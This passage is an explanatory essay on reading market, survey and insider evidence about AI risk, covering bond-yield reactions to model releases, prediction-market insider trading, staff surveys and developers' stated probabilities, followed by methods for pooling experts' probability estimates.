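| AI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
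| AI forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold, and it comes from the shorter window, although Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. They note that doubling the smaller p-value for each test gives a single p-value covering both windows, which is about 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that yields fall around releases in general.

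### Good news and bad news about progress

A release can also disappoint people. To separate the two cases, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be announced. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after it. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

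As the table shows, the evidence for a fall in yields comes from the good-news releases. Around the others, yields changed little compared with random dates. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ, especially when both are small. A third, more direct test checks whether yields fell most around the releases that moved the forecast most. For 10-year Treasuries, the rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings) was 0.50 in the shorter window. In the longer window it was only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

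The fall around good-news releases held up in most of the other checks:

- It kept its direction when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases, though some combinations made it statistically insignificant.
- It remained significant for longer bonds after they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news.
- It also remained significant for long bonds when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, government data releases or Treasury auctions. This makes it less likely that companies simply release models around events that push yields down anyway.
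- They found falls in each of three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), although each estimate was imprecise.

Strangely, yields didn't rise around the bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases may have been good news in other respects. On another Metaculus question, forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones. But this probability was nearly always above 95% from autumn 2023, so the averages depend almost entirely on releases in 2022 and 2023, only two of which were bad news.

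Apart from brief deviations early in the window, neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 behaved differently around model releases than around random dates. This is puzzling because news that changes expectations about AI should affect the value of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the leading AI companies. Nvidia's shares fluctuate a lot, which could hide a modest effect, but if releases changed investors' view of the whole economy's future, one might expect some sign of it in share prices.

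### What changed from the 2025 version

The first version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025. The September revision, which took the present title, used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi compared median yields over the shorter window and relied on the permutation test. The 2026 version doubles the number of dates, drops DeepSeek from the main sample, and adds the regression for overlapping windows, the time-shift test and the sorting by Metaculus forecasts.

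The September version also tested whether yields moved more than usual around releases, in either direction, as they should have if investors were learning a lot about AI on those dates. The moves were of ordinary size but tended to be downward, which Andrews and Farboodi said was the opposite of what they had anticipated. They also found a significant fall in the dollar, which mostly disappeared in the larger sample.

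Andrews and Farboodi have also become more cautious in their interpretation. In 2025, they emphasized that investors had lowered either their growth expectations or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 version gives more weight to rival economic models in which good news about AI can lower yields, for example by making government debt safer. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

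### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi translate yields into beliefs using a simple model in which everyone fares the same. They assume AI affects long-run growth only after about ten years, so they look at forward yields, the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. For example, if a 10-year bond yields 2% a year and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, the forward yield for the second decade is about 3% a year.

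Greater uncertainty about growth would affect forward yields more for loans that end later. A change in average growth, or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, would instead shift them all by the same amount. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no tilt, but a general fall of 0.098 percentage points per release compared with an average date. They therefore set uncertainty aside, which leaves two terms of the interest-rate formula:

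change in yield = change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome + γ · change in yearly growth

If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, it must have fallen by 0.098 points. If only expected growth changed, it must have fallen by 0.049 points (0.098 / 2, assuming a risk aversion γ of 2). These are alternative explanations of the same change in yields, so they should not be added together.

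They aren't limits on what investors believed either. For example, expected growth could have *risen* by 0.05 points if the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.198 points, since −0.198 + 2 × 0.05 = −0.098.

The extreme outcome could be either extinction or limitless abundance, since both would make money useless. Even if we knew a release had made investors think such an outcome less likely, we couldn't tell whether they had become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it.

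The estimates look implausibly large when added up over 30 releases. They imply a total fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. A probability can't fall below zero, so if the chance of an extreme outcome fell that much, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% a decade, unless their estimate rose again between releases. That would be a far more dramatic view of AI than the median ESPAI researcher's. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the figures are surprisingly large and the assumptions restrictive, so they turn to other explanations.

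### The price-ratio test

Although bond prices can't separate extinction from abundance, Andrews and Farboodi found a way to check whether a change in the chance of either could account for everything they observed. Take two assets that pay out on the same date. Let D be the chance that an extreme outcome makes money useless before then, and let a and b be the prices investors would pay if they could rule that out. The actual prices are (1 − D) · a and (1 − D) · b, so their ratio is

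(1 − D) · a / ((1 − D) · b) = a / b

and D cancels out. Suppose an ordinary bond would cost 50 cents and an inflation-protected one 80 cents if D were zero. If D is 10%, they cost 45 and 72 cents, but the ratio is still 0.625. If the ratio changes around releases, something other than D must have changed too.

Andrews and Farboodi compared the prices of ordinary Treasuries with those of inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) of the same maturity. The ratio between them hardly changed for short maturities, but for longer ones ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS. The rise was marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and more significant for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that a lower chance of an extreme outcome was the only cause of the changes in yields. The rise suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

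Even with this result, a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could still explain the entire fall in real yields, with lower expected inflation as a separate development. Suppose the yield on 20-year TIPS falls by 10 basis points and the yield on 20-year Treasuries by 15. The 5-basis-point difference, compounded over 20 years, raises the ratio by about 1%, whether the real yield fell because of less fear of extinction, less hope of abundance or lower expected growth.

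The test also pools good-news and bad-news releases. Around bad-news releases, Treasury yields fell relative to TIPS yields at all maturities, while TIPS yields moved much as they did around random dates. Part of the change in the ratio therefore seems to come from releases that had little effect on real yields.

### Why would open models push yields up?

The companies in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Other companies publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or modify the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

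The yield on 30-year Treasuries fell by 17.6 basis points for a closed model and rose by 12.8 for an open one, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. The rise on its own is only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and in some other checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The 30-basis-point difference between the two groups is much better supported. Björkegren also compared it with the differences produced by randomly splitting the same release dates into two groups, and this test supported it too. The test assumes that nothing else about the timing separates open from closed releases, but it doesn't require releases to fall on random days.

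Across all 47 models, the effect on yields was close to zero. So if the changes reflect beliefs about AI, AI releases overall may not have made investors much more pessimistic about growth or much less likely to expect extreme outcomes. The huge totals from adding up closed releases could partly result from leaving out the releases that moved yields the other way.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so a reaction to technical progress alone would not explain the difference. Björkegren suggests that open models may let more companies invest in AI, which would increase demand for credit and push up yields. Investors might also expect open models to raise growth by spreading the gains more widely. Or they might expect open models to increase existential risk. Critics warn that users can remove the models' safeguards. All three explanations predict higher yields, so we can't tell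 which is right from the direction of the change.

Björkegren's results also cast doubt on the role of good news. He used the same Metaculus question to divide releases by whether the forecast moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in how yields responded. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, for a total of 44 dates, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less significant. The pattern may hold only for closed models. Björkegren's estimates slightly support this, but he calls them extremely imprecise.

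### Overlapping windows and early movement

The windows around the 30 releases overlap, so the releases are not separate tests. The longer window covers 61 trading days per release, or 1,830 in total, but the whole period contains only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls in more than two windows. The regression separates the effects correctly only if every release has the same effect and the effects of overlapping releases add together. If GPT-5 had a larger effect than Grok 4, the estimates blend the two in ways that are hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi call the regression an imperfect solution that is better than ignoring the overlap.

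Overlapping windows make it especially hard to compare open and closed models. OpenAI released the closed model o1 on 5 December 2024, and Meta released the open model Llama 3.3 the next day. Their windows are almost identical, so we can learn very little from this pair about whether open and closed models affect yields differently. That comparison has to rely on releases that were further apart.

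In the 2026 version, yields also begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders see models early. The evaluation organization METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, but that is too late to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks before a release. Björkegren mentions that a Polymarket contract on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days ahead, though he adds that information about the model's quality had been leaking for months. We would expect yields to move early if investors learn from leaks, but also if something unrelated to AI happened to lower yields around those dates.

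Dating model releases involves judgement. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi moved Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024, replaced the December 2024 release of o1 with its September preview, and moved Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to January 2025. Each choice may be reasonable, since companies often announce a model, preview it and release it widely on different days. But moving a date by several weeks can change which yield movements are matched to a release, and leaving out a few releases at a time doesn't test the effect of such changes. A stronger test would fix the companies, the window and the dating rule in advance, then apply them to models released from 2026 onwards.

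## What can outsiders learn about AI developers' own beliefs?

Bond investors learn about a new AI model when its developer announces it or the news leaks. By then, the people who built it have known for months how well it works and what went wrong in testing. Their beliefs about AI risk could therefore be better informed than anyone else's, but those beliefs are unusually hard to measure.

Suppose a researcher named Ines takes a job at a leading AI company. She now sees unreleased models, but her contract forbids her to discuss them. Much of her pay comes in shares, which could lose value if people decided the company's products were dangerous. If she thinks a disaster is likely, she can also try to prevent it, and she may then lower her estimate of the risk because she expects to succeed. An outsider who hears her lower estimate can't tell whether she has seen reassuring test results, is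 protecting the value of her shares or has become more confident in her team.

### Trading on company secrets

Prediction markets might reveal confidential information, because a trader can profit from a secret without telling anyone what it is, and her trades move the public price. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has promoted this as an advantage, saying in 2025 that the site creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

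Suppose a contract on whether a company will launch a product this month trades at 50 cents. One order in ten comes from an employee who knows the answer, and the rest are randomly for YES or NO. If the launch is going ahead, 55% of orders will be for YES (the insiders' 10% plus half of the remaining 90%). If it isn't, 45% will be. Each YES order therefore multiplies the odds of a launch by 55/45. Once YES orders outnumber NO orders by ten, the probability of a launch is about 88%, and a dealer should have raised her price accordingly, even though she can't tell which customers are insiders.

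The same example shows how insiders can damage a market. A dealer who sold YES at 50 cents would lose money on average, because YES has a 55% chance when someone wants to buy it. She has to sell YES at 55 cents and buy it at 45, and the gap widens as the share of insiders grows. Ordinary traders bear that cost on every trade, so some will leave.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report at length. The data company Unusual Whales had examined bets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. In one cluster,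 13 new wallets appeared in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, with $309,486 bet on the right outcome.

This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any of the 60 wallets belonged to an insider. One person can open 13 wallets, and outsiders can pick up rumours. We would also need to know how many new wallets made similar bets and lost. If 1,000 newcomers each bet on an outcome that has a 30% chance, about 300 will win by luck, and anyone who looks only at the winners will find many well-timed bets. Two days after OpenAI ousted Sam Altman in November 2023, another account bet that he would return as chief executive, and made over $16,000. By then, the press was reporting talks about his return, so someone who had only read the news could have placed the same bet.

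The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, had the same difficulty with bets on US military operations. As NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"* describes, the group searched Polymarket for accounts that opened, quickly won a large bet on an unlikely outcome and in many cases disappeared. It acknowledges that luck could explain some of them. Its filter also missed Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of making $400,000 with classified information, because he built up his position more slowly. (Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.)

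Prosecutors claim to have more direct evidence in a case involving another AI developer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that software engineer Michele Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool and then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, making a profit of about $1.2 million. The bets were on which celebrities would appear among Google's most searched people of the year, not on AI, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. Spagnuolo allegedly changed his bets as the internal data changed, according to an Associated Press report in WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*. In September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss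 the charges, Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports.

Insiders are probably a small minority even among well-informed traders, most of whom seem to rely on research or skill. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They attributed most price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices, to 3.14% of the accounts, or about 54,000. They identified only 1,950 accounts as candidates for trading on non-public information. However, the number of accounts doesn't show how much each group moves prices.

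### Should companies and regulators stop them?

A ban on insider trading removes the traders who know most. When the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for public comments on prediction markets in March 2026, it noted that a price may be a more reliable guide to an event's probability if informed people trade, but that their trading may also lead to manipulation, unfairness and misuse of inside information. It also asked how to treat events that one person or a small group controls.

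OpenAI's leaders can choose whether and when to make the announcement that would settle Polymarket's AGI contract, so an executive who bought YES could help bring about the event she had bet on. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date, as Polymarket's AGI contract is.

Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that enforcement has depended on whether a trader misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Under that test, someone who works out a launch date from public job adverts is probably safe, while an employee who bets on a date from an internal calendar is not. The consultancy warns that overreach by regulators could discourage legitimate research.

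Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception and had updated its policy before it dismissed the employee. Google declined to comment at the time, but after Spagnuolo's arrest it told CBS News that betting with confidential information was a serious breach of its policies.

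The platforms now police insiders too. Polymarket has rewritten its insider-trading rules, and Kalshi checks suspicious traders against social media and employment records. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026. The CFTC's proposed rules cover data on each customer's occupation and employer. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC publishes notice of proposed rulemaking for prediction markets* reports that the regulator considers this data particularly important for detecting insider trading. The CFTC has since adopted permanent data-reporting rules for some event contracts, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*.

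If these measures work, prices on AI contracts will increasingly reflect the views of people outside the companies. Even without the measures, we might learn little about risk from the prices. The suspicious OpenAI trades concerned product launches and Altman's job. An employee can know when a launch is scheduled, but nobody at the company knows whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

Employees also have less incentive to trade on what they know about AI risk than on what they know about upcoming launches. An employee who buys YES at 30 cents two days before a launch she knows about will more than triple her money within days. A colleague who sees worrying test results might raise her estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2040 from 5% to 10%. If a contract on that disaster trades at 5 cents, her expected payout is 10 cents in 14 years, which is worth less than 6 cents today at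 4% interest, so she would be risking her job for an expected profit of under a cent per contract.

### Asking the staff

A company can also ask its employees directly, as Anthropic has done when judging whether a new model could automate AI research. It has published the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. One threshold in its 2025 safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests could no longer convincingly rule out that a model had this ability, so Anthropic gave more weight to the opinions of staff who used the models in their own work.

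| Model | Respondents | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought the model had crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None thought it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One thought it was already such a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months' work on the tools |

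For the previous release, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with the Mythos Preview numbers, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

These samples are very small. If the 18 respondents for Mythos Preview had been a random sample of a large research staff, one positive answer would be compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 27% of the staff agreeing. The respondents may also differ from the rest of the staff. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose some of the heaviest users of its coding tool. They knew the model's strengths and weaknesses better than most, but heavy users tend to be less likely to dislike a tool.

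Loyalty could bias employees' answers in either direction. Employees who own shares and are proud of their work may overrate the model. They also know that crossing a threshold can bring extra safeguards and delay a release, which gives them a reason to answer no. Either motive could affect their answers without anyone lying, because the question is open to interpretation. A "drop-in replacement" might be a system that completes most of the tasks a new researcher receives, or one that a manager could leave unsupervised for weeks. Two people who have seen the model do the same things could disagree about whether it qualifies.

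A follow-up conversation can clear up such misunderstandings, but if the company questions only the people who answered yes, the number of positive answers can only stay the same or fall. Someone who said no because she took the question to mean a far more capable system would never get to correct her answer. Respondents may also find it awkward to defend an inconvenient answer to a colleague. The company could avoid much of this by explaining the terms in advance and having an outside organization collect the answers anonymously.

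The surveys also asked how much more productive the models made people, and the median answer for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was 100%, meaning twice the output. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about current models, but people may still find it hard to judge their own speed.

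Even a perfect version of these surveys would measure beliefs about what a model can do, not about how dangerous it is. A respondent might see no risk in Claude being able to replace a junior researcher, or might fear its successors despite thinking that Claude itself isn't that capable. ESPAI asked about extinction, but it probably reached too few people at the leading companies. We would learn much more from an anonymous survey that asked everyone at these companies ESPAI's extinction questions.

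### Letters, resignations and stated probabilities

More than 1,100 people from AI firms had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter when it launched in July 2026. This suggests that many of the people building advanced AI think the industry is moving too fast to be safe, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance might sign because she considers even that far too high, while a colleague who gives it 20% might refuse because she thinks a slowdown would let less careful developers take the lead.

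People can also sign because their colleagues have, because they worry about jobs, or because they want a common rule to hold back competitors. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If 5,000 employees could have, 1,100 signatures would be 22% of them, but if 50,000 could have, only about 2%. Those who didn't sign may disagree with the letter, fear their managers, or never have read it. As with ESPAI, the signatures are good evidence that some insiders worry, but poor evidence of what the typical employee believes.

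People who resign can give up much more than people who sign statements. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is hard to explain as a bid for attention, so it is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that he was right, or that colleagues who had seen the same models agreed with him.

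A resignation may also be a judgement about an employer rather than the technology. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned the same month that Kokotajlo's case became public and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. His move suggests that he thought the danger depends on who builds advanced AI and how, and that he was not certain every company's efforts would end in disaster.

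Departures also change whose beliefs later staff surveys measure. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and 20 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% while the other 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of the more worried group resigns, the average among the remaining staff falls to about 8%, even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who compared surveys from before and after the resignations might conclude that the staff had seen reassuring evidence.

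Executives sometimes state probabilities outright. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. These figures imply a chance of 30/70, or about 43%, that it will happen by the second date if it hasn't happened by the first. They suggest that Clark expects very rapid progress, but they don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, since such a system might or might not be safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that question more directly in September 2025, when he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

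Critics often suspect that AI developers' warnings about AI are marketing, because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. Warnings can also make a company look responsible and encourage rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But warnings can also frighten customers and lead to rules that hurt the company itself, so it isn't obvious that companies benefit from exaggerating the danger.

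We can test the marketing explanation by looking at what people said before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the concern to promote the company, although he may still choose to mention it when it suits OpenAI. Clark's forecast is useful in a different way, since people can check it by the end of 2028.

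### Shares, pay and spending

Employees' financial decisions may reveal little about whether they fear an AI catastrophe, even if those decisions seem more honest than their words. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. CNBC reported that they sold $6.6 billion worth out of a permitted $10.3 billion, and that people inside the company saw the shortfall as a vote of confidence. Those who kept shares may well have expected the price to rise. But someone who fears a catastrophe in the 2030s could also keep her shares for now, planning to sell at a higher price while there is still time to use the money.

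Selling shares is just as ambiguous. An employee who expects the world to end soon has a reason to sell and spend the money, but so does one who wants to buy a house. Anyone with 90% of her wealth in a single company would be wise to sell some of her shares, whatever she thinks about AI. A large sale by somebody who already had plenty of cash and other investments would be more informative, but it would still more likely reflect doubts about the company's valuation than fear of extinction.

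High pay is also weak evidence that AI developers fear extinction. Workers usually demand extra money for dangerous jobs, such as mining, because they can avoid the danger by working elsewhere, but a researcher who turns down a job at an AI company still faces the risk of extinction. Even if she thinks that risk is 50%, she has no reason to demand extra pay for it, though she might want compensation for a guilty conscience. Competition for scarce skills is enough to explain the large salaries.

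For a similar reason, owners may invest heavily in AI while fearing it. Suppose an investor expects that, if humanity survives, shares in an AI company will triple in value and safe bonds will double. If d is the probability of extinction, each dollar invested has an expected useful value of 3(1 − d) in the shares and 2(1 − d) in the bonds. The shares are better for any d below 100%, so we can't infer from her choice how likely she thinks extinction is.

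This assumes that her investment doesn't affect the risk. The founder of a leading company can't assume that. Let d now be the probability of a catastrophe if her company stays out of the race, and e the amount that taking part adds to it. G is what she gains if the company takes part and the world survives, and L is how bad she considers a catastrophe, in the same units. Taking part is worthwhile to her if

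(1 − d − e) · G > e · L

Suppose e is 0.1 percentage points. If d is 1%, she should go ahead as long as she considers a catastrophe less than 989 times as bad as the gain is good. If d is 20%, the limit falls only to 799 times. If e then doubles to 0.2 points, the limit halves to 399. Her decision depends much more on how much danger she thinks her own company adds than on how much danger she sees overall.

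If a founder believes that her company is more careful than its rivals and would make a catastrophe less likely, then e, the extra risk from her taking part, is negative, and she should take part even if she expects no profit. If she thinks rivals will build the same systems anyway, she may put e close to zero. She could therefore spend heavily while privately giving catastrophe a 20% chance. Her spending may also reflect expected growth or fear of falling behind. Or she may be giving too little weight to other people's lives, since even 0.1 percentage points of extra extinction risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

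## How should differing answers be combined into one number?

To calculate the expected deaths from an AI project, we need a single probability of catastrophe, but experts rarely agree on one. Suppose five experts put the chance of an extinction-level outcome by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. Their mean is 21.2% and their median is 5%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 5.3%. The choice of rule can change the estimate by a factor of about four.

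### Three pooling rules

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the experts is right and has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall probability is

0.2 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 21.2%

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The mean of their answers is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

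The median is the middle answer, so it describes the panel's typical member. It is also a sensible estimate of the risk if extreme answers mostly come from mistakes, such as misreading the question.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, and an 80% chance to odds of 4. For n experts, the pooled odds are

o = (o₁ · o₂ · … · oₙ)^(1/n)

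For the five experts, o is 0.0556, which converts to a probability of 0.0556 / 1.0556, or 5.3%. This rule suits a panel whose members are all seriously estimating the same thing and are as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low.

Combining forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds ensures that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. In an example from the online discussion *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of their odds implies a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of no rain. The geometric means of their probabilities are 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%.

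The table shows what happens when one of the five experts changes her answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 21.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 5% becomes 10% | 22.2% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 80% becomes 20% | 9.2% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The expert who says 80% contributes 16 of the mean's 21.2 percentage points. If the most optimistic expert's answer changes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. An analyst would have to drop such answers or replace them with a small number, and the number she picks can determine the result.

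Supporters of the geometric mean like how it handles new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn something that triples their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, which raises the pooled probability from 5.3% to 14.3%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises to 30.4%, whereas tripling the odds implied by the original mean would give 44.7%. *Aggregating forecasts* cites theoretical support for the geometric mean from Allard and colleagues and empirical support from Satopää and colleagues. However, someone who thinks one expert is right should also give more weight to the experts who had considered the new evidence likely. With those weights, the arithmetic mean rises to 44.7%, the same result as tripling the original mean's odds.

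The geometric mean can also depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose one expert gives human extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 9%, and another gives them 9% and 1%. Both put the chance of one or the other at 10%. If the analyst takes the geometric mean of the answers for extinction, disempowerment and "neither" separately, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, each disaster gets 3.1%. The total is about 6%, although both experts said 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each disaster and 10% in total.

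### Means and medians in real surveys

In ESPAI's 2023 round, the mean was nearly twice the median for extremely bad long-run outcomes (9% against 5%) and more than three times the median on the general extinction question (16.2% against 5%). Answers can't go below zero, so a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up more than low estimates can pull it down. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading a median of 5% to mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

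Whether opinion seems to have changed can depend on the choice between mean and median. According to Grace and colleagues, the mean probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed the same.

Medians also don't have to add up to 100%. For the five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These total 75%, so they can't serve as one set of probabilities. The means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which total 100%.

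The mean suits calculations of expected loss. If an extinction-level outcome would do harm H, a respondent who gives it probability p expects a loss of p · H. The average expected loss across respondents is the mean probability times H. On the general extinction question, using the median instead would give less than a third of that loss.

This reasoning gives every answer equal weight, including careless ones. If one respondent in ten typed 50% to say "I have no idea", those answers would contribute five percentage points to the mean but affect the median much less.

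The Summit survey's mean (34%) and median (25%) are closer together in relative terms than ESPAI's, partly because nobody at the Summit answered below 5%. Still, the nine people who said 70% or more contributed at least 10.7 points to the mean, or nearly a third of it.

Neither the median nor the mean shows whether opinion has split into camps. Suppose five experts say 1% and six say 41%. The median is 41% and the mean is 23%, which none of the experts believes. If one expert switches from 41% to 1%, the mean falls to 19% but the median falls to 1%. The median is stable only when many answers lie near the middle.

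Surveyors can avoid this problem by publishing the spread of answers. For example, the middle half of ESPAI's 2024 answers on extinction ran from 1% to 25%. Respondents at the two ends probably share some views, since 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

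### Experts who read the same reports

The average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, because people's errors partly cancel out. But they cancel out only to the extent that people make different errors. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the average of n experts is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1, which is a weak correlation. The 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 would then be worth about ten independent experts, and surveying a million more would not raise the number above ten. The error band around a survey average doesn't include this problem, because it shows only how much the average might change with a different random sample of respondents.

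AI researchers share many sources, including earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues note that previous ESPAI rounds received much public attention and many researchers had taken one before. Someone who remembers a headline about a 5% risk, and answers 5% for lack of a better idea, increases the number of respondents but provides no new information.

### When should a pooled forecast be more extreme?

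Pooling can also make a forecast too cautious. Suppose two analysts both give an event a 50% chance. Each then finds a different piece of evidence and moves to 70%. Their mean, median and geometric mean are all 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

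Extremizing tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power a, which is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

Extremizing with a = 2 changes the two analysts' 70% to 84%. But if both had read the same report, 70% would have been the right answer, and extremizing would count the report twice.

Extremizing with a = 2 reduces the five experts' geometric mean from 5.3% to 0.3%, and a = 1.5 reduces it to 1.3%. Both calculations assume that the experts would have said 50% if they had no evidence, which is a strange starting point for human extinction. Suppose instead that two experts start at 1%, and each finds different evidence that raises her estimate to 5%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 21.5%, but extremizing the experts' 5% with a = 2 lowers it to 0.3%.

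A forecasting platform can use thousands of settled questions to test whether extremizing helps and which value of *a* works best. Nobody can do that for extinction, and there is no agreed starting point. Experts on AI risk have also read many of the same arguments, so extremizing their answers seems more likely to add error than remove it.

### Whose answers should count for more?

An analyst can give some experts more weight than others. If she counts the expert who says 80% twice, the mean of the five answers rises from 21.2% to 31.0%. If she counts that expert half as much as the others, the mean falls to 14.7%.

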